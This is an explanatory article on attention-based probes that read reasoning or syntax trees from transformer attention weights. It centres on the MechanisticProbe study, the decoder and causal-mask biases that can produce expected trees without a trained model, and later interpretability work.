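# Do Reasoning Trees Read from Attention Weights Come from the Model or from the Probe?

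## What is an attention tree probe, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, in which every position in the text takes in material from other positions in proportions called attention weights. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1. The network computes the weights afresh for each input, and anyone with access to the model's internals can print them. A table of attention weights looks much like a diagram of what depends on what, and since 2018 researchers have been turning these tables into trees, at first the syntax trees of sentences and more recently trees of reasoning steps.

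An attention tree probe is any procedure that takes attention weights as input and returns a tree or parts of one. The tree can match the correct steps of an argument for reasons that have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so a match alone does not show that the model went through those steps. The tree can also differ from the correct one even when the model reasoned well.

### Where attention weights come from

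A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions in parallel, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with eight heads per layer. The smaller version of BERT, the Google model that most of the syntax studies examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

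Inside a head, each position $i$ yields three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + m_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d} + m_{il})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $m_{ij}$ is a mask term. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query at $i$ fits the key at $j$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the numbers in a workable range. The rest of the formula, the softmax, turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at position $i$ is then the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Note that the weights are relative. A head has no way of giving weight to nothing, even when the text holds nothing that it needs.

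Models that write text, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, have a causal mask. The term $m_{ij}$ is 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, no position gives any weight to later positions, and every entry above the diagonal in the table of weights is 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it has to predict. BERT, which learns by filling in blanks, has no causal mask, so its positions can give weight to positions on either side. This difference matters because much of the older work on syntax concerns BERT, while the work on reasoning trees concerns models with a mask.

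A layer adds its output to the vectors it receives rather than replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it consists of the original token vector plus everything that earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the same description. When a probe reads a tenth-layer attention weight on the word "cold", it is therefore reading a weight on the vector at that position, which by then also contains information from other words. This is one reason why attention weights can differ from the actual flow of information.

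### What a reasoning tree is

The example below comes from *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023), which took it from a dataset of simple facts and rules in English. The letters are added here.

- A: Erin is cold.
- B: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- C: If someone is rough then they are white.

The question is whether Erin is white. A reasoning tree has statements as its nodes, and its edges show which statements combine to give which conclusion. The dataset's tree for this question is a chain, the simplest kind of tree. A and B together give "Erin is rough", which combines with C to give "Erin is white". The height of a node is its level in the tree, counted from the statements where the argument starts, so A has height 0, B has height 1 and C has height 2. The reference tree is the one that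 the dataset or the researcher treats as correct.

One can also reach the same answer by first joining B and C into a new rule, that cold people are white, and then applying it to Erin. The order becomes B, C, A, and the logic is just as good. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that "we do not know which one the LM uses".

The dataset is ProofWriter (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), and its harder questions can have more than 3,000 possible proofs. These proofs still leave out some routes, because every edge links a fact to a rule or a rule to a fact, so no step can merge two rules. The proofs also contain intermediate conclusions, such as "Erin is rough", that don't appear in the input. A probe based on attention weights over the input therefore has no position to match them to.

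Some arguments use the same statement twice, so their structure is not a tree. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore recovers directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Its probe uses vectors from the residual stream rather than attention, but several of the same doubts apply to it.

### From weights to a tree

An attention tree probe starts by collecting the attention weights, one for every pair of tokens in every head of every layer. For an input of 100 tokens, LLaMA produces millions of weights. Every probe therefore discards most of them, and the researcher decides how.

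The weights connect tokens, but the nodes of the tree are words or whole statements, so the next step is to pool the weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) adds up the weights that go to the pieces of a word and averages the weights that come from them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1. For longer units, *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) averages all the weights between the tokens of two utterances. Researchers can also average all the heads, or examine each head separately and report the best. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) ranks the heads by their accuracy on sentences with known syntax and adds a further head to the average only if the accuracy rises. This kind of probe trains no parameters, but the reference trees help determine which heads it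 uses.

The pooled weights then become scores for possible edges. Researchers usually delete the special markers that begin and end a text, since these can receive a large share of the weight. They must also decide how to handle direction, because a word may give weight to its parent in the tree or receive weight from it. The method in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) multiplies the two weights between a pair of words, so that only mutual attention counts. This works for BERT, but under a causal mask one of the two weights is always 0, so every product is also 0. The probe in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) takes the larger of the two weights, which would avoid this problem.

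The decoder, the step that turns scores into a tree, can be untrained or trained. The simplest untrained decoder links each word to the word with the strongest weight. These links may not form a tree, since two words can each link to the other. A maximum spanning tree algorithm instead finds the way of connecting every word without a loop that has the largest total score. It returns a complete tree from any table of numbers, even random ones. Raganato and Tiedemann applied this algorithm to a translation model, in work described by the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020). Htut, Phang and colleagues later used both decoders in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019). The spanning tree algorithm must also be given the root, which Htut and colleagues took from the reference tree. They concede this may have raised their results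 slightly.

A third untrained decoder suits nested phrases better than links between words. It starts with one score per word, cuts the sentence at the word with the highest score, and then cuts each part the same way until only single words remain (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019, *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*). *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) applies a related method to attention. The method keeps only the strongest weight in each row of the table, scores every possible phrase from the remaining weights, and splits each phrase where the two resulting parts score best.

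Trained decoders learn from examples for which the reference tree is known. Clark and colleagues fitted a linear classifier in which the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all heads $k$, and each head has two trained parameters, $w_k$ and $u_k$. MechanisticProbe, the method of Hou and colleagues and the main attempt so far to read reasoning trees from attention, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier instead. For each statement, it finds the labelled examples with the most similar attention weights and assigns their label, such as "height 1". The classifier fits no parameters, but it does depend on labels.

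Clark and colleagues' figures show how much training a probe can change the result. The best single BERT head, decoded by strongest weight, found the right parent for 34.5% of words in newspaper text. The linear classifier, using all 144 heads, reached 61%, and 77% when it also received vectors describing the words themselves. Part of the rise from 34.5% to 61% is surely real, because different heads specialise in different relations and only a combination can show what they hold together. But the classifier also learned from the reference trees which heads to weight most heavily, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, object to an older view of probes as thermometers. They prefer to think of them as "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well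 as their materials.

### What the scores count

The last step is to compare the result with the reference tree. For trees made of links, the usual measure is the attachment score, the percentage of nodes for which the probe finds the right parent. The undirected attachment score is more lenient because it counts an edge as correct whichever way it points. In the example of Erin, the reference tree has two edges, from A to B and from B to C. A probe that returned the chain backwards, from C to B to A, would have no directed edge right but an undirected score of 100%. A probe that returned the other valid order, B to C to A, would share one of the two edges with the reference tree and score 50% on either measure, even though the model might have reasoned correctly and the probe might have recovered that reasoning correctly.

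Where the probe is a classifier that sorts statements by usefulness or by height, the usual measure is macro-F1. For each label one computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

with $TP$ the number of items that correctly received the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it and $FN$ the number that should have received it and did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 2 of 24 statements are useful and a classifier calls all of them useless. It is right in 92% of cases. Its $F_1$ is 0.96 for "useless" and 0 for "useful", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.48. The measure does penalise the lazy answer, but a value close to one half may still mean that the probe has found nothing.

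### Two errors and four sources

A false agreement occurs when the probe reports the reference tree but the model does not follow it. A false disagreement occurs when the probe reports no tree, or a tree other than the reference, but the model follows the reference tree or an equally valid one.

These errors matter because people build such probes to distinguish reasoning from shortcuts. Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether language models solve problems step by step or fall back on memorised answers, and a correct answer can come from either. A model might chain the two rules about Erin, or it might have learned from thousands of similar exercises that the answer tends to be "true" when the last word of the question also ends one of the rules. The shortcut works here but would fail if the rules no longer led back to Erin. False agreement would lead researchers to mistake this shortcut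 for reasoning. Barez and colleagues classify probe findings in general as correlations, which do not count as evidence about mechanism until someone intervenes on the model.

A recovered tree can come from the model's computation, the input text, the architecture or the probe. Researchers want only the first, but the others can mix with it in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a model with a causal mask might have attention weights that are pure noise, and a probe might link each statement to the earlier statement with the strongest weight. The correct tree in this example links A to B and B to C. If the text lists the statements in the order A, B, C, the probe can only link B to A, which is correct. It links C to A or B with equal chance, and only the link to B is correct. The undirected score therefore averages 75%, although the network has computed nothing of interest. If the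 order is A, C, B instead, the mask forces a link between C and A, which is wrong, and B gets a correct link either way. The score is then always 50%, so changing the sentence order alone lowers the average score by 25 points.

The text also has an influence in real networks. In Clark and colleagues' data, the best BERT head for linking a noun to the noun it modifies, as in "stock market", was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the rule "choose the next word". *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to a model's written reasoning steps with attention to the same sentences in shuffled order. The measure of attention differed by 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning. It differed by 0 to 6 points for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which the paper takes to mean that the attention followed the position of the steps and not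 their content.

The probe's contribution can be deliberate. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) describes an optional term, added to the scores, that makes the trees lean to the right, as English syntax trees tend to do. More often the lean is an unintended effect of the algorithm. Researchers can separate the sources of the lean, at least for syntax. In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), the researchers first looked for a decoder that favoured neither direction, then for a way of computing the scores that favoured neither, and compared the language models only after both were in place.

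## What did the main attempt to read reasoning trees from attention find?

The first attempt to read reasoning trees from attention weights was MechanisticProbe, which Hou and colleagues presented at a language processing conference in December 2023. They hypothesized that when a model answers a question in several steps, its attention weights contain a tree of those steps, and that a simple classifier can find it.

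### The three tasks

In the first task, which is artificial, GPT-2 receives 16 numbers in random order and must produce the k-th smallest. The reference tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the k-th smallest as its root. If k is 3 and the three smallest numbers are 7, 19 and 23, all three are leaves and 23 is also the root. This tree reflects the idea that one must pick out the small numbers before one can say which of them is the largest. GPT-2 as released gets no answers right, so Hou and colleagues finetuned it (trained it further) on this task alone, with 980,000 lists and a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. The finetuned copies were right 99.6% of the time for k = 1 and 91.3% for k = 8.

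The other two tasks use English text and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. One uses ProofWriter, the dataset that the Erin example comes from, and requires the model to answer "true" or "false". Hou and colleagues kept only questions whose trees have a depth of 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, because deeper questions can have more than one valid order. At depth 0, a single statement answers the question. At depth 1, the tree usually consists of a fact at height 0 and the rule that applies to it at height 1, like statements A and B about Erin. The input also contains up to 22 irrelevant statements.

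The researchers tested two versions of LLaMA on ProofWriter. The few-shot version had four solved examples in its prompt and no further training. Four examples worked best, and with none or eight, LLaMA did little better than guessing. The second version, whose attention parameters were finetuned, answered every question correctly.

The last task is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams. Another research group had annotated some of them with reasoning trees, including 469 questions with trees of depth 1 and 539 with trees of depth 2. These were too few for finetuning, so the model was tested only with few-shot prompting, and it answered about 56% of the questions correctly.

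### From attention weights to two classifications

For a list of 16 numbers, GPT-2 computes 36,864 attention weights (12 layers × 12 heads × 16 × 16 positions), counting the zeros from the causal mask. Hou and colleagues first kept only the 2,304 weights from the last position, because the model predicts the answer from the vector at that position. They then averaged the 12 heads in each layer, which left 192 weights, or 12 for each number.

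They did check the first of these steps. For k = 2, they fixed the two target numbers at positions 8 and 12 and looked at the attention weights from all positions, after removing the 40% of heads that depended most on position. At most positions, as at the last one, the lower layers concentrated on both numbers and the top layers on the answer. The check covers only GPT-2 on the number task.

LLaMA needed two more steps. Since a statement in English has several tokens, Hou and colleagues pooled the weights between the tokens of each statement and the tokens of the question. Their text describes a mean over the tokens of the statement, followed by a maximum over the tokens of the question. The printed formula, however, takes a maximum both times:

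$$A^{\text{cross}}_{\text{simp}}(l,h)[i] = \max_{t_{j'} \in Q}\Big(\max_{t_{i'} \in S_i} A(l,h)[i',j']\Big)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ the head, $S_i$ the statement and $Q$ the question. The two versions can rank statements differently. If one statement receives weights of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 and another receives 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13, the first ranks higher by maximum and the second by mean (0.14 against 0.11). They probably used the mean, since a footnote justifies it on the grounds that a maximum cannot separate statements with many words in common. The indices in the formula also seem to be reversed. Under the paper's definition, they select the attention weights from statements to the question, which the causal mask sets to 0. The published code is therefore a safer guide than the formula for repeating the experiment.

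In the last step, Hou and colleagues dropped layers by switching off the attention in one layer after another, starting from the top, and leaving it off if accuracy hardly fell. This removed the top 13 of few-shot LLaMA's 32 layers on ProofWriter and the top 15 on ARC. It removed 18 layers from the finetuned model. Accuracy fell by about 2% in each case. Dropping layers is the only simplification based on what the model needs to produce its answers. For a ProofWriter question with 24 statements, the few-shot model is left with 19 layers of 25 values, or 475 numbers instead of several million.

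Even from 475 numbers it is hard to predict a whole tree, so MechanisticProbe splits the problem in two:

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A) \cdot P(G \mid V, A)$$

$G$ denotes the reasoning tree, $V$ the set of statements in it, and $A$ the simplified attention weights. One nearest-neighbour classifier sorts all statements into useful and useless. A second assigns heights to the statements that are useful according to the reference tree, rather than to those the first classifier selected, so it only has to put them in order.

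Heights are enough to rebuild the tree because the trees are simple. Each can have any number of leaves but only one intermediate node at each height, so each statement has only one possible parent. MechanisticProbe therefore never predicts an edge. If a tree had two rules at height 1, the heights would not show which facts went with which rule. In the number task, the second classifier only has to identify the largest of the k smallest numbers. On ProofWriter, it has to distinguish the rule from the fact.

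### The score

Hou and colleagues report each result relative to a random-model baseline, the score of the same probe on a network of the same design with untrained weights:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

$F$ is the macro-F1. A score of 0 means the probe did no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and a score of 1 means it made no mistakes. For k = 2, the second classifier had a macro-F1 of 99.47% on finetuned GPT-2 and 73.18% on the untrained network, so the score is (99.47 − 73.18) / (100 − 73.18), or 98.0%. On GPT-2 as released, its macro-F1 was 78.72%, which gives a score of 20.7%.

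The same gain in macro-F1 raises the score more when the baseline is high. In this example, one point of macro-F1 adds 3.7 points to the score, but with a baseline of 50% it would add 2. The paper gives the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the score turns negative if the untrained network does better. This happened at k = 7, where GPT-2 as released had a macro-F1 of 51.11% and the untrained network had 51.75%. The paper's table shows only "< 1" there.

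### Results for the number task

The table gives scores in percent. "Selection" refers to the first classifier and "height" to the second.

| k | Selection, as released | Height, as released | Selection, finetuned | Height, finetuned | Accuracy, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.09 | – | 92.94 | – | 99.63 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 20.65 | 93.71 | 98.05 | 99.42 |
| 4 | 20.73 | 8.04 | 88.34 | 92.52 | 94.89 |
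| 6 | 24.82 | 11.18 | 86.89 | 95.06 | 92.62 |
| 8 | 22.30 | 1.06 | 78.73 | 93.93 | 91.29 |

Two of the paper's scores for other values of k do not match its own raw figures, though neither mismatch changes the overall result. At k = 5, the raw figures give a height score of 1.4 for GPT-2 as released, but the paper reports 13.81. At k = 7, they give 94.9 for the finetuned model, but the paper reports 91.56.

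The comparison between finetuned GPT-2 and GPT-2 as released is the strongest evidence in the study. Both models have the same architecture and were tested on the same kind of lists with the same probe, so the large differences between them must come from training. Hou and colleagues got similar scores when they finetuned only the attention parameters or only the feed-forward networks. The exception was a model finetuned only on its bias terms, which solved just 77% of the lists.

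It is less clear that the scores show two steps of reasoning. The root of the tree is the answer, so a high height score may mean only that the last position gives a distinctive weight to the number the model is about to produce, however the model found it. The selection score does not have this problem, at least for larger k, because most of the k smallest numbers are not the answer. But GPT-2 as released, which cannot do the task at all, also has selection scores of more than 20 from k = 4 onwards, so some sensitivity to the size of numbers evidently exists before any training on the task.

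Hou and colleagues then tested in which layers the information appears by giving the classifiers the attention weights of the first layer only, then of the first two, and so on up to all 12. The selection score was high after the first few layers, while the height score stayed low until layer 10. They conclude that the lower layers find the k smallest numbers and the top layers choose among them. Averages of the attention weights, with the numbers sorted by size, show the same order. One would expect this order if the model followed the tree, but also if the top layers simply held the answer shortly before the model produces it.

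A harder version of the task had 64 numbers and values of k up to 32. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15% as k grew. The selection score stayed above 30, but the height score dropped to 0 at about k = 20. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that the model works through the steps in sequence and that the second step fails before the first. That may be right, but a height score that only measures attention to the correct answer would also drop when the model no longer finds that answer.

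### Results for questions in English

For ProofWriter, the scores depend heavily on how many statements the input contains. The table shows questions of depth 1, again in percent.

| Statements | Accuracy, few-shot | Selection, few-shot | Height, few-shot | Selection, finetuned | Height, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
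| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

With 24 statements, the probe can barely identify the useful ones in few-shot LLaMA. Its macro-F1 is 53.25%, against 48.40% for the untrained network and about 48% for a classifier that labels every statement useless. The selection score of 9.39 is also lower than most of the number-task scores for GPT-2 as released, which could not solve that task. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that a score this low is weak evidence.

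The height scores are much higher, and most of the paper's evidence for LLaMA comes from them. But they show only that someone who already knows which statements matter can tell from the attention weights which is the fact and which is the rule. The selection score measures how well the attention weights identify the statements that matter. The paper does not combine the two classifiers into a single score for the whole tree. If it did, the score for long inputs would presumably be low.

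The finetuned model answers every question correctly at every length, yet its selection score falls from 48 to 17 as the input grows. The simplified weights probably show less of what the model does on longer inputs, for instance because the shares must add up to 1 over more tokens. The model is unlikely to be getting worse at finding the statements it needs, since its answers stay correct. Finetuning raised both scores at depth 1, which Hou and colleagues read as a sign that training on answers makes the model follow the tree more closely. But at depth 0 the selection score was lower for the finetuned model (49.08) than for the few-shot model (57.21).

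ARC shows the reverse pattern. Selection scores were 97.49 for trees of depth 1 and 96.49 for trees of depth 2, while height scores were 61.73 and 53.40. So the probe found the useful statements almost every time, even though the model got more than 40% of the answers wrong. Attention to the right statements is not sufficient for solving the problem, and a nearly perfect selection score is weak evidence of whether the model reasoned well.

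The order of the layers was similar to that in GPT-2. On ProofWriter, few-shot LLaMA's selection score levelled off at layer 2, while its height score rose until the middle layers. When Hou and colleagues scored each height separately, the statements at height 0 stood out in layer 2 and those at height 1 only later. ARC gave the same result for the two main scores. Since each score uses all the layers up to a given point, a late plateau can also mean that the classification is harder and needs more input. The agreement between two models and three tasks is still some evidence for the layer order.

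### What Hou and colleagues concluded

Hou and colleagues conclude that "LMs indeed reason mechanistically", by which they mean step by step along the tree and not from memory. Their strongest evidence is as follows. The probe finds almost nothing in a GPT-2 that cannot do the task and nearly the whole tree in one that can. The classifiers are too simple to solve the reasoning problems themselves, and the score already subtracts what an untrained network would give. The parts of the tree appear across the layers in the order one would need them. Removing heads that focus on numbers of a particular size lowers GPT-2's accuracy, and LLaMA tends to be right more often where the height score is high. Hou and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, limiting the claim to "many cases" in the abstract and writing in the final section only that models "may indeed be reasoning" in this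 way.

They also name several limits. The tasks are simple, and the trees resemble chains. Averaging over all heads hides that heads can have different functions, which they expect to matter most in models with few layers and many heads. The method works only where the answer is a single token. It does not cover problems that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning first, as the reasoning models that followed usually do.

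### What became of the method

Later papers have sometimes cited the result without the caution. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents MechanisticProbe as mechanistic evidence that models "indeed internally perform multi-step reasoning". But since 2024, researchers studying attention and reasoning have mostly used parts of the procedure without predicting a tree.

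Pooling weights over whole statements is the part of the method that has lasted best. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) adds up the weights on each statement in a long text to retrieve the facts a question requires. Facts needed for the second step of an argument often received a lot of weight even when the model left them out of its written reasoning, which supports Hou and colleagues' basic idea. But irrelevant tokens also received high weights, especially at the beginning of the prompt and among the most recent tokens, so the raw weights were not enough to pick out the facts.

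*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the same kind of pooling to long written reasoning, which MechanisticProbe could not handle. For each head, it averages the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then looks for heads in which a few sentences receive most of the weight from much later sentences. It aims to find the sentences that matter and does not use a reference tree. The paper considers it plausible that these sentences exert their influence through attention, but warns that the weights need not reflect a causal link.

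Averaging attention over heads can blur patterns that are visible in single heads. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked at single heads in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, as it solved a ProofWriter problem. In one head, each token attended mostly to itself. In another, many later tokens attended to the same derived fact, such as "Gary is round". A third showed short diagonal lines, which appear when the model copies a phrase word by word. Nguyen and colleagues used these patterns to choose heads, then strengthened the link between a rule's label and its text in those heads, which improved the model's reasoning. They did not try to recover a tree.

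Even a single head's attention pattern can be misleading. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a head in Mistral 7B that concentrates its attention on the correct fact, as the heads that fetch facts do. The paper puts this head in a different class because further tests suggested that it does not directly move the fact to the position where the model answers.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), one of the most direct successors, analyzes a small transformer trained on a symbolic task that requires moving through a tree. Some of its heads copy information from one level of the tree to the next, and because they sit in consecutive layers, the model climbs one level per layer. A transformer can therefore use attention to follow a tree, much as Hou and colleagues supposed. However, the evidence here comes from working out what the heads do, and the network is far smaller than LLaMA and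 was trained only on this task.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), a later paper by the group that studied Qwen3, replaces the outputs of heads in larger models instead of looking at attention weights. It splits each inference into three decisions: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. For each decision, about 3% of the heads accounted for most of the model's choice. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their influence was more spread out. Many of these heads act at the positions of the facts and rules, and MechanisticProbe discards the weights from those positions in its first step. The models and prompts are different, so this does not refute the earlier results, but it makes the restriction to the last token harder to defend.

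Researchers who still look for the shape of the reasoning have largely moved from attention weights to the vectors in the residual stream. Zhong and colleagues also use ProofWriter, but they train separate probes for a statement's depth, for the distance between two statements and for whether an edge connects them. These probes allow for arguments that branch. In one example, "Fiona is green" supports the conclusion that Fiona is nice both directly and through a chain of three other conclusions, which heights alone could not represent. The probes do much better than versions that receive only the text of a single statement, only word counts, or shuffled labels. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also uses shuffled trees as a baseline. It finds depth and distance clearly when the model moves through small binary trees and more faintly when it does school mathematics. Both groups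 also change the vectors to see whether the model's answers change.

Criticism of such readings has also become more pointed, although critics seldom name MechanisticProbe. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined models that reason in vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had found signs of a systematic search through a graph in one such model, Coconut, and attributed them to a feedback loop in its design. Aswal and colleagues found the same signs in a model without the loop. When they removed Coconut's intermediate vectors, its accuracy on the graph task fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model did not need the vectors that contained these signs. Aswal and colleagues conclude that neither attention nor readable structure can establish a mechanism without matched controls and causal tests.

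Barez and colleagues (November 2026) recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. Their standards for a good study include a simple probe, results for each layer, repetition with different random seeds, a control task and a causal test. MechanisticProbe meets these standards rather well for a method from 2023. Its classifiers are simple, Hou and colleagues report results for each layer, and repeated runs with other seeds gave roughly the same results. But its baseline is an untrained network rather than a control task with random labels, and its causal test covers only GPT-2 and the number task.

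## How can the extraction method produce the expected tree by itself?

The step that turns attention weights into a tree can produce part of the expected tree even without a trained model. Researchers have measured this effect most carefully on syntax trees, because linguists had already annotated thousands of sentences and because typical tree shapes differ between languages. Probes for reasoning trees often use similar decoders, and nearly all of them read models with a causal mask, so the findings apply to reasoning trees too, although the effects may be larger or smaller.

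### A decoder that leans to the right

English syntax trees tend to branch to the right. In "she knew that he had left", each new phrase sits at the end of the one before it, which gives the bracketing (she (knew (that (he (had left))))). A decoder that returns right-branching trees whatever the scores are will do well on English. Dyer and colleagues found this fault in the splitting algorithm that several groups had used to show that neural networks discover syntax without any training on trees.

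The algorithm repeatedly cuts a sentence just before the word with the highest score. If that word is the first in its part, the cut falls just after it. This second rule causes the problem. After a cut before a word, that word comes first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next cut in that part always separates it from the words that follow.

Some trees are therefore out of reach. The sentence "some trees grow branches leftwards" has the structure ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate "some trees" from the rest, the algorithm needs the highest score on "grow". But then it must cut between "grow" and "branches", which belong together. Of the 14 binary trees for five words, the algorithm can return the other 13. The number of reachable trees for $n$ words follows from

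$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\,a_{n-k}, \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1$$

The first term covers the cases where the first or last word has the highest score, and the sum covers the words in between. A cut before the second word adds no new trees, because a top score on the first word gives the same ones. For ten words, the algorithm reaches fewer than half of the possible trees (2,327 of 4,862).

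The bias toward right-branching trees is easiest to see with three words. If the first or second word has the highest score, the algorithm cuts after the first word and leaves the last two together. It joins the first two only if the third word has the highest score. Random scores therefore produce the right-branching tree twice as often as the left-branching one. In a longer sentence of $n$ words with random scores, the last $\ell$ words form a phrase with probability $2/(\ell+1)$ and the first $\ell$ words with probability $1/(\ell+1)$, for any $\ell$ between 2 and $n-1$.

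Dyer and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much this bias affects F1, computed over phrases instead of labels. On newspaper sentences of up to ten words, the algorithm reached 37.5 with random scores. Drawing every binary tree with equal probability gave 33.7, and the mirror image of the algorithm, which cuts after the highest-scoring word, gave 31.6. On sentences of all lengths, the three figures were 19.9, 18.3 and 16.8.

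The choice between the two versions mattered even more with a trained network. Dyer and colleagues used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, and scored each word by how much of its memory the network erased at that step. On short sentences, the original algorithm reached 60.1 and its mirror image 46.3 from the same scores. The 13.8-point difference is more than twice the 5.9 points found with random scores, so subtracting a random baseline would not remove the effect of the choice. Some of the difference may be legitimate, however. A network that erases much of its memory at a word has probably just finished a phrase, in which case the cut belongs before that word.

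### Finding the stage that causes the lean

Dyer and colleagues' analysis applies to one algorithm. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* introduced a test for any combination of model and method. If one writes every English sentence backwards, a right-branching language becomes a left-branching one with the same words and the same phrases. The branching gap is

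$$B = m(t, g) - m(t', g')$$

where $m$ is the score, $t$ the extracted tree and $g$ the reference tree, and $t'$ and $g'$ are the same for the reversed language. A method without a lean should have a gap near 0. A positive gap on English means that it leans to the right.

The finished trees don't show which stage caused a gap, so the researchers put random numbers into one stage at a time. They first gave random scores directly to three decoders. ATTNSPAN scores whole phrases, DIST splits a sentence at the highest-scoring point between two words, and MART comes from earlier work on BERT. They then kept DIST, which had shown no bias, and computed its scores from random attention weights, once with a causal mask and once without. The table gives F1 on English, averaged over ten runs.

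| Source of the tree | English | Reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores, ATTNSPAN | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 |
| Random scores, DIST | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| Random scores, MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| Random full attention, DIST | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Random causal attention, DIST | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| Always right-branching | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |

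Random numbers decoded with MART scored 26.11, higher than the 24.93 that a trained BERT reached with DIST, so comparing the two scores without considering the decoders would rank noise above BERT. With MART, the trained BERT scored 35.82 on English, the same as always branching to the right, and 19.52 on reversed English.

The decoder and the mask also produced a lean toward right-branching trees in other languages. In Chinese, where right-branching trees do better than left-branching ones, the gaps were +10.39 for MART and +4.12 for random causal attention. In the German data, where left-branching trees do better, the gaps were −8.12 and −3.90 because the same lean lowered the score.

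The researchers compared trained models only after these steps, using DIST and vectors from the residual stream. The gaps were −0.30 for BERT, −2.24 for GPT-2 and +2.50 for an LSTM. GPT-2's scores varied by about 1.5 points between training runs, so the GPT-2 and LSTM gaps are weak evidence of a bias in the models themselves.

The test can miss some biases. ATTNSPAN has no branching gap, yet it scores about three points more than random trees in both directions. The researchers suspect that it favours balanced trees, which split each phrase near the middle. A balanced tree read backwards is still balanced, so this bias would not produce a branching gap.

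### Why a causal mask leans to the right

The result for random causal attention matters most for reasoning trees. DIST compares the attention weights of neighbouring words and cuts where they differ most. Under the causal mask, the first word can attend only to itself, the second to two positions, the third to three, and so on.

Suppose each word attends equally to itself and every earlier word. The first word has the weights (1), the second (½, ½) and the third (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A simple measure of the distance between two rows is half the sum of their absolute differences. This distance is 1/2 between the first and second words, 1/3 between the second and third, and 1/4 between the third and fourth. The decoder therefore cuts off the first word, then the second, then the third, and returns a perfectly right-branching tree. The distance measures that researchers use fall in the same way. With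 random weights, the order of the cuts is less regular, but the early distances still tend to be the largest.

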